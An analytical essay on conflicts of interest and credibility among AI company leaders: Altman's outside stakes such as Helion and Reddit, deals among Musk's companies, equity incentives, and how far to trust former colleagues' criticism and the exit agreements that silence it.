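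In *Strayed from the Path*, the law firm Sidley concludes from *Dodiya v. Franklin* that a board loses these protections if its process was grossly negligent or if it misinformed shareholders. But the law presumes that directors are disinterested if they count as independent under stock exchange rules, and those rules barely address friendship.

Many people saw Delaware's safe harbor amendments as an attempt to win back companies that were thinking of leaving the state, according to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026). The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the amendments in February 2026, including their application to past deals.

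The change gives committees more power and outside shareholders less. A controlling founder has a say in who sits on the board, and therefore on its committees, but not in who the other shareholders are. For someone like Altman, who controls no votes, disclosure matters most, because the directors' approval protects a deal only if they knew the important facts about his interest in it.

### Altman and Helion

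Helion Energy, a start-up in Washington state, is trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion. Altman became its chairman in 2015 and personally provided $375 million of the $500 million it raised in 2021, according to GeekWire. Testifying in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, he confirmed that he owned about a third of the company. Documents in the case valued his stake at about $1.65 billion at the end of 2025.

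OpenAI needs enormous amounts of electricity, and Altman testified that finding energy and computing power takes up "a huge percentage" of his time there. Until March 2026, he was also on the board of a company that hoped to sell energy.

Altman first asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion in late 2022, and vouched for it as a good deal, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt* (2026). Shivon Zilis, then a director, remembered a proposal for a large energy agreement as "super out of left field", because Helion hadn't shown that its technology worked at scale. She testified that the board knew Altman and Brockman had stakes in Helion and that neither man voted (Local News Matters, 2026). Zilis has four children with Musk and was testifying in his lawsuit, so she is not a neutral witness. But her account supports Altman on disclosure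 and recusal, and she objected to the deal itself.

OpenAI and Helion signed an agreement in 2024 that gave OpenAI a way to buy power from Helion in the future. Altman said he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it. When Musk's lawyer asked what recusal had meant in practice, Altman said it covered the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms, which leaves out suggesting the deal and arguing for it.

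This gap matters most for a proposed deal that the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2026. Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026) summarises the Journal's account, in which Altman proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion as part of a round of up to $1 billion. Helion was short of cash and behind on its promises to demonstrate a breakthrough. The deal would have valued it at about $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation.

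A smaller, hypothetical stake shows the incentive. Suppose someone owns 10% of a company valued at $5.5 billion, a stake worth $550 million. New investors then put in $1 billion, at a valuation of $35 billion including their money. The company issues them new shares, which reduces the owner's stake to about 9.7%, worth $3.4 billion. The owner has gained about $2.85 billion on paper without spending anything.

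An investor who put in $500 million at that price would own about 1.4% of the company. If the company were really worth $6.5 billion (its earlier $5.5 billion plus the $1 billion it had just raised), those shares would be worth about $93 million. The investor would have lost about $400 million, and the deal would have made the existing owner appear several times richer.

Altman's real stake was about three times as large as this one, so his paper gain would have been close to $9 billion. Paper gains can vanish, but investors can borrow against them in the meantime. The Journal reported that Altman has pledged start-up shares as collateral for a line of credit at JPMorgan and has used the money to make further investments.

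Employees who reviewed the proposal doubted that Helion's technology was viable, and some avoided an internal channel for discussing the deal because they feared that their messages might end up in court. This should worry directors who depend on staff to tell them whether a deal is good, because Altman's absence from the final decision wouldn't help them much if his employees were afraid to write down what they thought.

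OpenAI declined to invest. In March 2026 it instead reached a second agreement with Helion, which gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power by 2035. Altman testified that he knew about this agreement but not its details. He left Helion's board the same month. A Helion spokesperson told GeekWire that his departure would let the companies explore future partnerships.

The refusal is the best evidence that OpenAI's checks can work against Altman's wishes. It also seems to have been a good decision, because OpenAI would have paid more than twice the price that other investors later accepted. Helion later raised $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion, according to Tech Times' *Helion Raises $465 Million at $15.5 Billion as Sam Altman's Fusion Bet* (2026).

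Altman still gained from the new price. If he neither bought nor sold shares, his stake rose to about $4.6 billion. The power agreement may have contributed, since Helion mentioned it to prospective investors. A right to buy electricity that doesn't exist yet may cost OpenAI very little, but it shows investors that Helion has a famous customer waiting. Helion also has an agreement to supply Microsoft from 2028, so OpenAI isn't the only company to take it seriously.

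Altman also reportedly asked SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, to back Helion while SoftBank was finalising a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. Recusal at OpenAI doesn't address a request like this, because SoftBank makes the decision. The Journal reported no sign that Altman linked the two investments. He wouldn't have needed to, because an investor about to put $40 billion into a company has a reason to stay on good terms with its chief executive.

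### Reddit, Stoke Space and Merge Labs

Musk's lawyer showed in court a list of nine companies that had done business with OpenAI and in which Altman held or had held shares. Helion was the largest, and the list also included stakes of $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing. OpenAI has a $10 billion computing deal with the chipmaker Cerebras, but Altman's $3.2 million stake in Cerebras is too small a part of his fortune to give him much reason to distort the deal.

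Altman's investment in the social media company Reddit was a more serious case. His shares were worth more than $600 million when Reddit went public in 2024, and two months later OpenAI signed a deal to use its content. Altman took part in the negotiations. He testified that the deal grew out of mediation under threat of legal action, that the board wanted him there because he knew the most about it, and that the directors were to approve any final terms. He called this "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal", though most people would probably expect a recused executive to stay out of the negotiations. The board may have had good reasons for the arrangement, but it relied on the directors noticing if he had been too generous to Reddit. He had sold the shares by the end of 2025.

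In the summer of 2025 Altman proposed to Stoke Space, a rocket company, that OpenAI buy it or take a controlling stake. Altman and Stoke discussed building data centres in space. The Journal found that Altman's husband had invested in Stoke through Hydrazine, the family office that manages the couple's investments. People close to OpenAI said the talks were no longer active. Buying a whole company would create a larger conflict than buying its products, because an existing investor can usually sell every share at the agreed price.

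Altman helped to set up Merge Labs, which develops devices that connect brains to computers, and he sits on its board. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it was backing the company. Altman's spokesman said that he owns no shares in Merge, according to Oninvest's *Some OpenAI shareholders ponder replacing Altman ahead of IPO*. He therefore shouldn't profit directly from the investment, but as a director of both companies he owes each a duty of loyalty and can't get the best price for both. He may also want Merge to succeed for reasons other than money, since it competes with Musk's company Neuralink.

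### Brockman's stakes in Altman's companies

Conflicts of interest are harder to police when a leader's colleagues share them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that he owned shares in Helion and Cerebras, and that he held the Cerebras shares while OpenAI was discussing whether to buy Cerebras. He also has a share of Altman's family office. The share was worth $10 million when Altman gave it to him in 2017, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026). If the family office is the entity that invested in Stoke, Brockman had an indirect interest in that proposal too.

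Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money, learned of the gift from Altman at the time and warned Musk that Brockman might have "a greater allegiance to Sam". Musk forwarded the warning to Brockman with two question marks. When asked in court whether he was loyal to Altman, Brockman answered, "I don't know I would say it quite like that."

Brockman's stake in OpenAI is worth nearly $30 billion, so he now has far more to lose from harm to OpenAI than he could gain through Altman's family office. Altman's gift of a share in that office matters more for judging Brockman's years as a director. Brockman chaired the board until the day it dismissed Altman, and because he owned part of Altman's private investments, he was badly placed to question them. Altman had at least told Musk's side about the arrangement, so he wasn't hiding it from everyone.

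### Altman's defence and the audit committee

Altman said that he generally recused himself when he might have had a conflict, and that he didn't believe he had misled people in business. Bret Taylor, who has chaired the board since Altman's return, supported him in court. Taylor said Altman had been forthright and had sent the directors a note of his conflicts before they updated their policy, The Standard reported. He also called Altman "proactive and transparent", according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman’s Investments Face Scrutiny From Oversight Committee*.

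The Journal reported, however, that some of the directors who removed Altman in 2023 had known so little about his investments that they couldn't tell how he might benefit from OpenAI's deals. Taylor joined the board only after the dismissal, so he can't contradict them about what Altman had disclosed earlier. Altman may have become more open after seeing what happened when directors didn't trust him. His portfolio would have been hard for anyone to follow. In 2024 the Journal counted stakes worth at least $2.8 billion in hundreds of start-ups, as Quartz noted.

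The new board set up an audit committee to review possible conflicts of interest of directors and officers, including Altman. OpenAI has not published details of the committee or of its strengthened conflict-of-interest policy, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee reviewed the Helion agreements, how large a stake Altman must report, or whether he may promote a company he owns to the staff who will evaluate it. The House Oversight Committee (2026) has asked for a briefing and for the committee's documents. OpenAI would also have to describe its larger related-party transactions if it went public. It had filed confidentially for an IPO by the end of June 2026, according to *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks* (Chang, 2026).

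OpenAI may have a good committee. It turned down Helion, and confidential discussion can help directors refuse a chief executive without humiliating him. But the policy contains no commercial secrets that would explain keeping it private, and publishing it would let employees see if Altman broke it.

### Deals among Musk's companies

Altman's conflicts come from minority stakes in other people's companies, whereas Musk has often run the companies on both sides of a deal. The most thoroughly examined example is Tesla's 2016 purchase of SolarCity, a maker of rooftop solar systems, for about $2.6 billion. Musk chaired both companies and owned about 22% of each, and two of his cousins ran SolarCity.

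Tesla's board approved the purchase of SolarCity without forming a special committee. Musk stayed out of some of the votes, but he had pressed the directors to consider the deal and spoke to their bankers. Tesla's other shareholders then approved it by a large majority. Some of them sued, and after a trial, a Delaware judge applied the entire fairness test and ruled for Musk in 2022. He found that Musk had been more involved than someone with his conflict should have been, but that Tesla had paid a fair price. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the ruling in 2023.

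The judge's criticism of Musk would apply equally to a chief executive who proposed a Helion deal and then recused himself from the vote. The case also shows how a stock market can help a court review a deal, because SolarCity's shares traded publicly and the judge could compare their market price with what Tesla paid.

Such evidence was scarce when xAI took over X in March 2025. Musk, who controlled both private companies, announced a share swap that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after subtracting its debt. Reuters reported at the time that he had not asked xAI's investors for approval and that one bank had advised both sides. Many investors owned shares in both companies, so if the deal mispriced either one, a gain on one holding would have partly offset their loss on the other. Investors who held only xAI shares had the most reason to object, because they now owned part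 of a shrinking social network at a price that Musk had effectively set.

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 in another exchange of shares, which valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. Musk again controlled both sides. Private companies don't have to publish how their boards reached such a decision, so outsiders know much less about who examined the price than they do in the SolarCity case. Few investors objected publicly, but that is weak evidence that they were content, since those who want to be invited to invest in Musk's next company have a reason to keep quiet.

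Tesla's investment in xAI met more open resistance, because Tesla has public shareholders and Musk doesn't hold most of its votes. At Tesla's annual meeting in November 2025, a shareholder proposed that the board authorise such an investment, and the directors made no recommendation. About 1.06 billion votes were in favour and 916 million against, with more than 470 million abstentions. The advisory proposal failed because Tesla's rules count abstentions as votes against.

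Two months later Tesla agreed to invest about $2 billion in xAI anyway. Nasdaq requires the audit committee or another independent group of directors to review such related-party transactions. Tesla told shareholders that it invested on the same terms as the other investors in the round. That is a good defence of the price, since several of those investors had no ties to Tesla and were risking their own money, but it doesn't address the objection of shareholders who thought Tesla should spend the $2 billion on cars and robots. SpaceX announced its purchase of xAI less than three weeks after Tesla agreed to invest, and the purchase turned Tesla's stake into a small holding in SpaceX.

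Some conflicts between Musk's companies involve no contract for a committee to review. In June 2024 CNBC reported that Musk had told Nvidia to send X and xAI thousands of AI chips that Tesla had reserved. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to turn them on, so they would have sat in a warehouse. He may well have been right, but Tesla's directors had no deal to vote on, and Musk was deciding for both the company that gave up its place in the queue and the companies that took it.

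Delaware's new rules don't apply to Tesla or SpaceX, which both moved their legal home to Texas in 2024. Even so, the special committees that the two boards formed in October 2026 to explore a merger are a better start than Tesla made with SolarCity. Tesla's committee has the harder job because, if it rejects the merger, its members will still have to work with a chief executive who wanted it. SpaceX's committee has to negotiate knowing that Musk can replace the whole board.

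### Whether a leader should own part of the company

Altman has no direct equity in OpenAI and was paid $66,000 in 2024. Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court* reports that he admitted in court to having an indirect interest through an investment by Y Combinator. He has often presented his lack of shares as a sign that he isn't motivated by money. Several Republican attorneys general see that lack as a problem and wrote to the securities regulator that his finances have "only limited alignment" with OpenAI's results.

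Simple arithmetic supports the attorneys general. Suppose a leader owns a fraction *a* of his own company and a fraction *b* of a supplier. If his company overpays the supplier by a dollar, he loses *a* dollars through his stake in the company and gains *b* dollars through his stake in the supplier, for a net gain of *b* − *a*. Altman owns almost nothing of OpenAI and about 30% of Helion, so he would gain about 30 cents from each dollar that OpenAI overpaid Helion.

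Giving Altman shares in OpenAI would reduce this incentive without removing it. In 2024 the press reported that OpenAI was considering giving him a 7% stake, though he told staff there were no current plans to do so, according to Fortune (2024). With 7% he would still gain 23 cents on the dollar. Musk owns far larger shares of his companies, but he has the same incentive whenever he owns more of one side of a deal than of the other.

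A 7% stake in OpenAI would, however, give Altman much more to lose from a scandal that damaged the company. At the valuation of about $850 billion reported by the press in April 2026, it would be worth nearly $60 billion, more than ten times his stake in Helion. It would also give him a much stronger personal reason to put OpenAI's profits ahead of caution, which the founders were trying to avoid when they set it up as a nonprofit laboratory.

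Holding no equity removes one conflict, between a leader's fortune and the company's mission. But it leaves him to make his money elsewhere, which moves the conflicts to outside companies, where directors and the public are less likely to see them. The arrangement is reasonable only if the leader also gives up, or at least stops adding to, large investments in companies that might do business with his own. OpenAI accepted a leader with no equity but did not insist that he limit his outside investments in this way.

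Selling the investment works best, as it did when Altman sold his Reddit shares. His Helion stake is harder to sell because few buyers could take a third of a private fusion company, and a forced sale might hurt the other investors. A blind trust, where a manager makes the decisions and keeps them secret from the owner, wouldn't help much because Altman would know it held Helion shares. OpenAI's board could instead forbid him to propose or promote any deal with Helion to OpenAI's staff or investors, and assign OpenAI's energy contracts with Helion to an executive who reports to the audit committee.

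## Public criticism by former colleagues

An audit committee can read a power contract, but to learn whether a chief executive is honest it relies mostly on people who have worked with him. Former colleagues are useful witnesses because they saw his conduct firsthand and he can no longer fire them. But their criticism has consequences for him only if a journalist or a court tests it and a board, regulator or investor then acts on it.

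Mira Murati's complaints about Altman went through most of these steps. In September 2022, while she was OpenAI's chief technology officer, she put some of them in a memo that she shared only with Altman. A year later she supplied most of the screenshots behind Sutskever's memo to the board, which dismissed Altman and then had to take him back. Lawyers in Musk's lawsuit later questioned her under oath, and jurors in Oakland watched the recording in May 2026. The jury decided that Musk had sued too late, so it did not have to decide whether it believed her, and Altman kept his job.

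### The evidence about Altman

Sworn testimony deserves the most weight, because a witness who lies risks prosecution and the other side can question her. Murati testified that Altman told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed models before release. When a lawyer asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no", as Harrison Dupré reported in *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026). She had checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026) quotes her as saying that Kwon's account and Altman's "were not the same thing".

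This appears to be the incident Sutskever described in his memo without having spoken to Kwon. Murati is a much better source, since she heard from both Altman and Kwon. But she could testify only to what Altman told her, not to what he believed at the time, and he may have misunderstood his lawyers.

OpenAI's former technology chief was also asked whether, by the autumn of 2023, she had thought Altman was honest. She paused for a long time and then said "Not always", according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*. She also said that he undermined her and set executives against each other. Her main concern, the article reported, was that he would tell one person one thing and another the opposite.

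Some of her testimony helped Altman. She had wanted him to remain chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* reports that she said her issue with him was chaos, not safety. Someone who only wanted to damage a competitor would probably have left this out. Her description also suggests that her complaint about the safety review was that she couldn't rely on what Altman told her, not that the model was dangerous.

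Murati's conduct in 2023 has critics too. At a Bloomberg conference in June 2026, she said OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she hadn't moved quickly to bring Altman back. *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, contrasts this with Helen Toner's testimony that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind blew and didn't realise that the outcome depended on her. But Toner's remark is about Murati's courage and doesn't contradict Murati's account of what Altman told her.

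During Altman's cross-examination, Musk's lawyer cited eight people, including Musk, who had said that Altman misled or lied to others. They may all be right, but some of their accounts are connected, which makes them weaker evidence than eight independent ones. Sutskever got much of his material from Murati, and Toner testified that the board's decision began when Sutskever confided his concerns.

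Documents written at the time don't rely on later recollection, and their writers didn't know how events would turn out. In her 2022 memo, Murati told Altman that "constant panic" about projects, people and goals was causing chaos and churn, and that OpenAI talked about focus while trying to do everything fast. The passages The Standard quoted are complaints about management. They support what she later said about chaos, but they contain no accusation that he lied.

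Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI before he left to start Anthropic, was harsher in his notes. Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire* quotes his conclusion that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." The notes are good evidence that he distrusted Altman at the time, but weaker evidence of what happened in any particular meeting, because a person who keeps a private file on a colleague is unlikely to record the colleague's good behavior.

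The New Yorker investigation of April 2026 combined these documents with more than 100 interviews. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz could compare accounts, read messages and put allegations to Altman, which no single former colleague can do. The NonZero Newsletter pointed out that many of the people who called Altman duplicitous were anonymous. Readers can't tell what those sources stood to gain, or whether two of them were repeating the same office story. The number of interviews also doesn't show how many people accused him. The investigation is most convincing where it relies on a document or a named person, and least convincing where an unnamed source sums up Altman's character.

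Two books from 2025 cover much of the same material. Altman gave interviews for Keach Hagey's *The Optimist*, and *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt about the accusations and shifting alliances behind his dismissal. OpenAI did not cooperate with Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, in which people close to Dario and Daniela Amodei recall the pair describing Altman's behaviour as gaslighting. This account is second-hand and comes from people close to a competitor. Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, described a third work, which two watchdog groups compiled from legal documents, press coverage and insiders' accounts. The compilation is useful for finding evidence, but treating it as a separate source would count the same witnesses twice.

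Social media posts are the weakest part of the record, although the author here is named. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who had worked under Altman for two years, posted in November 2023 that Altman was always nice to him but had lied to him on various occasions and had treated others worse. Irving, who by then worked at Google DeepMind, gave no examples.

### Altman's replies

Altman rejects the charge of dishonesty. Newsday (2026) reported that he testified, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," and said he disagreed with the witnesses who had described him otherwise. OpenAI's lead lawyer accused Musk's team of "character assassination".

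Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, testified that in all his direct experience Altman had been honest with him. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, said Altman had been "forthright with me and the other board members", according to The Journal's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk*. Both men have reasons to support Altman, since Achiam works for him and Taylor's board chose to keep him. But like Murati, they were reporting what they saw.

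Their evidence is compatible with hers. If Altman's fault is telling people what they want to hear, many colleagues will never notice, because they would have to compare notes with someone who heard the opposite. Achiam's testimony counts against the broadest accusation, that Altman lies to everybody all the time, but it has little bearing on whether he misled Murati about the lawyers.

In a blog post after the attack on his house in April 2026, Altman expressed regret over how he had handled the old board, welcomed "good-faith criticism and debate", and asked for calmer language about AI. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* objected that Altman had himself spent a decade warning that AI might end humanity. The column's author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Altman, who had called the New Yorker article "incendiary", also wondered in the post whether the attack showed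 the power of words. He had good reason to be frightened, but a suspected arsonist's crime has no bearing on whether Farrow and Marantz's article was accurate.

### Critics who became competitors

Several of Altman's critics now work for companies that would benefit if customers or investors lost faith in him. The table shows when each critic first recorded a complaint and when they acquired a competing interest.

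| Critic | Early record of a complaint | Interest in a competitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ilya Sutskever | Email to Altman and Musk, September 2017 | Co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 |
| Elon Musk | Email threatening to stop funding OpenAI, September 2017 | Founded xAI in 2023 |
| Dario Amodei | Notes from his time at OpenAI, which he left in late 2020 | Co-founded Anthropic in 2021 |
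| Mira Murati | Memo to Altman, September 2022 | Founded Thinking Machines Lab after leaving OpenAI in September 2024 |
| Helen Toner | Vote to dismiss him, November 2023 | None known |
| Jan Leike, former co-head of a safety team | Posts on leaving, May 2024 | Joined Anthropic the same month |

The dates matter because a competitor has a reason to criticise Altman whether or not he is honest. Suppose a competitor would call him a liar 90% of the time if he were one and 60% of the time if he weren't. The competitor's criticism should then raise someone's estimate that he is a liar only from 50% to 60%. Now suppose a colleague with nothing to gain would write the same thing privately 40% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. That would raise the estimate from 50% to 80%. A second such colleague who reached the same view independently would raise it to about 94%,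 while one who only repeated the first would add nothing. These percentages are invented, but they show why a private memo from 2022 can be stronger evidence than a speech from 2026.

The Information reported in March 2026 that Amodei had told Anthropic's staff in a memo that OpenAI's public messaging about a Pentagon contract was "straight up lies". The two companies were then competing for military work. Within days, Amodei apologised for the tone and said the memo didn't reflect his "careful or considered views". His old notes may also be unfair to Altman, but no competing company's contract depended on them.

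Early complaints may still be self-interested, however. According to Sutskever's deposition, Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman dismissed, so he was in a struggle for influence before he was a competitor. The New York Times report that Willison quoted relies on three people for the claim that Amodei and other researchers tried to get the board to remove Altman. Murati was an obvious candidate to succeed Altman and briefly did, but she supported his return, so ambition is an unlikely explanation for her complaints.

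Undisclosed interests are worse than known ones because others cannot take them into account. Shivon Zilis testified about the board's "extreme concern" over how ChatGPT was released. The Journal reported that, while acting as a go-between for Musk and OpenAI's leaders, she had not disclosed that Musk was the father of her twins. Jurors knew this by the time of the trial and could discount her testimony as they saw fit, but OpenAI's other directors had not had that chance.

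### Musk, Zuckerberg and Anthropic's founders

The most valuable document about Musk is the email at the top of the table. Sutskever wrote it in September 2017, on behalf of himself and Brockman, while the founders were negotiating over who would control a for-profit OpenAI. He told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control" over a very powerful AI. He also told Altman that he and Brockman couldn't fully trust Altman's judgement and didn't understand why he wanted the title of chief executive so badly. None of the four yet ran a competing AI laboratory, and because the email criticised both Musk and Altman, it was no use as an attack on either.

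Musk had replied to the point about control in an email that month, saying that he would control the company at first but that this would change quickly. At the trial, Sutskever testified that Musk's push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me". Altman added that when his co-founders asked what would happen to control if Musk died, Musk suggested that it might pass to his children. As the defendant, Altman had a strong incentive to give this account, though he named other people who were present and could have contradicted him.

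Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) reported that jurors also heard Musk described as hot-tempered and lacking the technical competence to oversee AI development. Founders who had lost patience with an investor might well make such claims. The claim about his temper is more likely to be right than the one about his competence, because colleagues can observe an angry outburst more easily.

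Evidence about Musk's conduct at xAI is weaker. In February 2026 The Verge quoted two unnamed former xAI employees, one of whom called safety "a dead org" at the company. Musk wrote on X that month that safety is everyone's job at his companies and that he sees no need for a separate department with no power. His answer partly confirms the complaint. He and his critics agree that xAI had no strong safety team but disagree about whether it needed one.

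Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, wrote in the New York Times in 2019 that Mark Zuckerberg was a good person whose focus on growth had led him to sacrifice security and civility. He called on the government to break up the company. Hughes had left in 2007 and ran no competitor, so he had little to gain, but he also hadn't seen Zuckerberg's recent decisions from the inside. Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of public affairs, replied that success brings accountability but that breaking up a successful American company is not the way to enforce it.

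Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to found a start-up, knew much more about its recent work. He told the Financial Times in January 2026 that staff had "fudged" some test results for Llama 4, the AI model Meta released in 2025. According to LeCun, Zuckerberg was furious and lost confidence in everyone involved. Meta had denied in 2025 that it trained the model on test questions, which is a different accusation. LeCun now competes with Meta for researchers, and he had disagreed with its AI strategy for some time. But his account is rather favourable to Zuckerberg, because it presents him as misled by his staff.

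Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, made much more serious allegations in her 2025 book, *Careless People*. She wrote that the company had worked on censorship tools to win access to China, and she told a Senate subcommittee that its leaders had misled Congress about this. Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality" and pointed out that Zuckerberg's interest in China was never a secret. The company also says it dismissed her in 2017 for poor performance and toxic behaviour. She was present at many of the events she describes, but published her account eight years after losing her job. The internal documents she cites are stronger evidence for her allegations than her recollections of executives' motives.

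Nothing comparable is public about Anthropic's founders. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team there, published a resignation letter in February 2026. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", both in himself and in the organisation. Anthropic thanked him for his work and told CNN that he hadn't been its head of safety. His letter is sincere, since he wasn't leaving for a competitor, but it is hard to check because it names no leader and describes no incident.

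Former colleagues at OpenAI have criticised Dario Amodei, but mostly as competitors. In February 2026, for instance, Altman called Anthropic's advertising dishonest after it mocked OpenAI's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Sutskever's testimony about Amodei's ambitions in 2020 is more useful, although wanting to run a research department is not misconduct.

The shortage of complaints is some evidence that Anthropic's founders treat their colleagues well, though it's weaker than it looks. Most of the damaging material about Altman came out through a failed dismissal and a lawsuit, and Anthropic has had nothing like either. Murati's memo, for example, might still be private if Musk hadn't sued OpenAI. Anthropic's former employees may also have had a lot of money at stake in its stock market listing, which would give them a reason not to criticize it.

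### What keeps former staff silent

Many people who leave an AI company have nothing to complain about. Others have signed a non-disparagement clause, a contract term that forbids them to criticise the company. Such a clause restricts speech much more than defamation law does. A former employee can defeat a defamation claim by showing that what they said was true, but a true statement can still break a contract.

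In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Unusually, those who refused could lose their vested equity (shares or similar rights they had already earned). Piper later published documents showing that OpenAI had given some people only a week to sign. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from the share sales that were their only practical way to turn equity into cash.

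Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign. The New York Times reported that his equity was worth about $1.7 million and was most of what his family owned. For someone in his position who saw a 10% chance that OpenAI would cancel the equity, refusing had an expected cost of $170,000. He kept the right to criticize the company, but doing so would earn him nothing. OpenAI says it never cancelled anybody's vested equity, but the threat could deter criticism without being carried out.

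Altman wrote that he was embarrassed and that he hadn't known about the provision but should have. Piper then reported that he had signed the incorporation documents of the company that held the equity, and that these gave OpenAI broad power to take it back. Either he misled the public, or he signed the documents without noticing that they gave OpenAI this power over his own staff's equity. The second is possible because chief executives sign long legal documents that they haven't read.

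Anthropic used milder terms. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong that the company had put non-disparagement clauses in its standard severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said it had never tied them to vested equity and had begun removing them on 1 June. He also said that people who had signed were free to disclose that they had, and regretted that some agreements had been unclear on this. Anthropic promised not to enforce the old clauses against anyone raising safety concerns. That promise would have given less protection to a former employee who wanted to accuse a founder of bullying or dishonesty.

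SpaceX had power over its former employees' shares too. TechCrunch reported in 2024 that the company could bar people from its share sales for "an act of dishonesty" against it, with the company judging what was dishonest. It could also buy back, for nothing, the shares of staff it dismissed for cause. Since SpaceX's listing, former employees who hold ordinary shares have been able to sell them on the open market, so the threat of being barred from the company's sales probably matters much less.

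Private arbitration makes a non-disparagement clause faster to enforce. Disputes go to an arbitrator instead of a court, usually with no public hearing and very little chance of appeal. When Wynn-Williams's book came out in March 2025, Meta sought an emergency ruling under the severance agreement she had signed in 2017. Within a day of publication, an arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book and making disparaging remarks. She did not attend the hearing. The arbitrator considered whether she had probably broken her contract, not whether the book was true. The order didn't bind her publisher.

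In September 2025 the British MP Louise Haigh told Parliament that Wynn-Williams faced a $50,000 penalty for every breach and was close to bankruptcy. Meta replied that she had agreed to the terms voluntarily and hadn't had to pay anything so far. Although it's fair to hold people to agreements they were paid to make, the public had no part in this one and lost the chance to hear her defend her claims, while Meta could keep attacking them.

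Leaders can also make it riskier to criticise them without using a contract. Yoel Roth, Twitter's head of trust and safety, resigned two weeks after Musk bought the company. He then criticised Musk's management in the New York Times. Musk later posted an excerpt from Roth's doctoral thesis that misleadingly suggested Roth wanted children to have access to adult services. Roth received threats and had to leave his home.

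While defending itself against Musk in court, OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to several nonprofits. A sheriff's deputy took one to the home of an advocate for an AI safety bill. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was directing or influencing these groups, which was a reasonable question in its legal dispute with him. One recipient was the Midas Project, which had helped compile the OpenAI Files. Its founder said OpenAI had asked for the names of former employees the group had talked to. That would have alarmed people who had spoken to the group in confidence.

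### What the criticism changed

The researchers who complained to OpenAI's board about Altman before leaving in 2020 did not get him removed. Their departure gave OpenAI its strongest competitor. That competition may have restrained Altman more than the board did then, but it didn't require him to explain anything.

The 2024 revelations about exit agreements had the quickest effect. Goldman (2024) described several prominent insiders quitting that month and accusing OpenAI of abandoning its principles, half a year after its staff had united behind Altman. Within a week of Piper's first article, the company dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from theirs. It made an exception for mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Senior people are the most likely to have negotiated those, so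 some of the best-informed critics may still be bound.

OpenAI probably gave way so quickly because it could not dispute the documents and the remedy was easy. Its current employees also had a stake in the outcome, since the same terms would one day have applied to them.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously. *A Right to Warn* asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms that cover criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to tolerate open criticism. It also asked them not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed. OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline.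 That October it published its policy on raising concerns. This was a modest response, because an internal policy can't give an outside body any authority over the company.

Former staff had more influence when they addressed someone with legal power. In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit, opposing the company's plan to end the nonprofit's control. One of them, Todor Markov, who had moved to Anthropic, called Altman a person of low integrity. OpenAI abandoned that part of the plan in May, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The attorneys general could block the restructuring, so they deserve most of the credit, but they were hearing from former employees who knew what OpenAI had promised its recruits.

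The New Yorker investigation and the trial revealed far more about Altman himself but led to less change. *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026), a discussion of the article, ends with the question of whether any of the legal issues the article raised could stop or correct OpenAI's course. The board took no public action against Altman, and the verdict a few weeks later removed the main legal threat to him. James Rubinowitz, a trial lawyer quoted in The Standard, thought the lasting damage was that investors could now read the testimony and judge Altman's credibility for themselves.

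Meta's attempt to silence Wynn-Williams helped make her famous. Her book sold about 60,000 copies in its first week in the United States and topped the New York Times bestseller list, and senators invited her to testify a month after the arbitrator's order. Zuckerberg kept his job and his majority of the votes.

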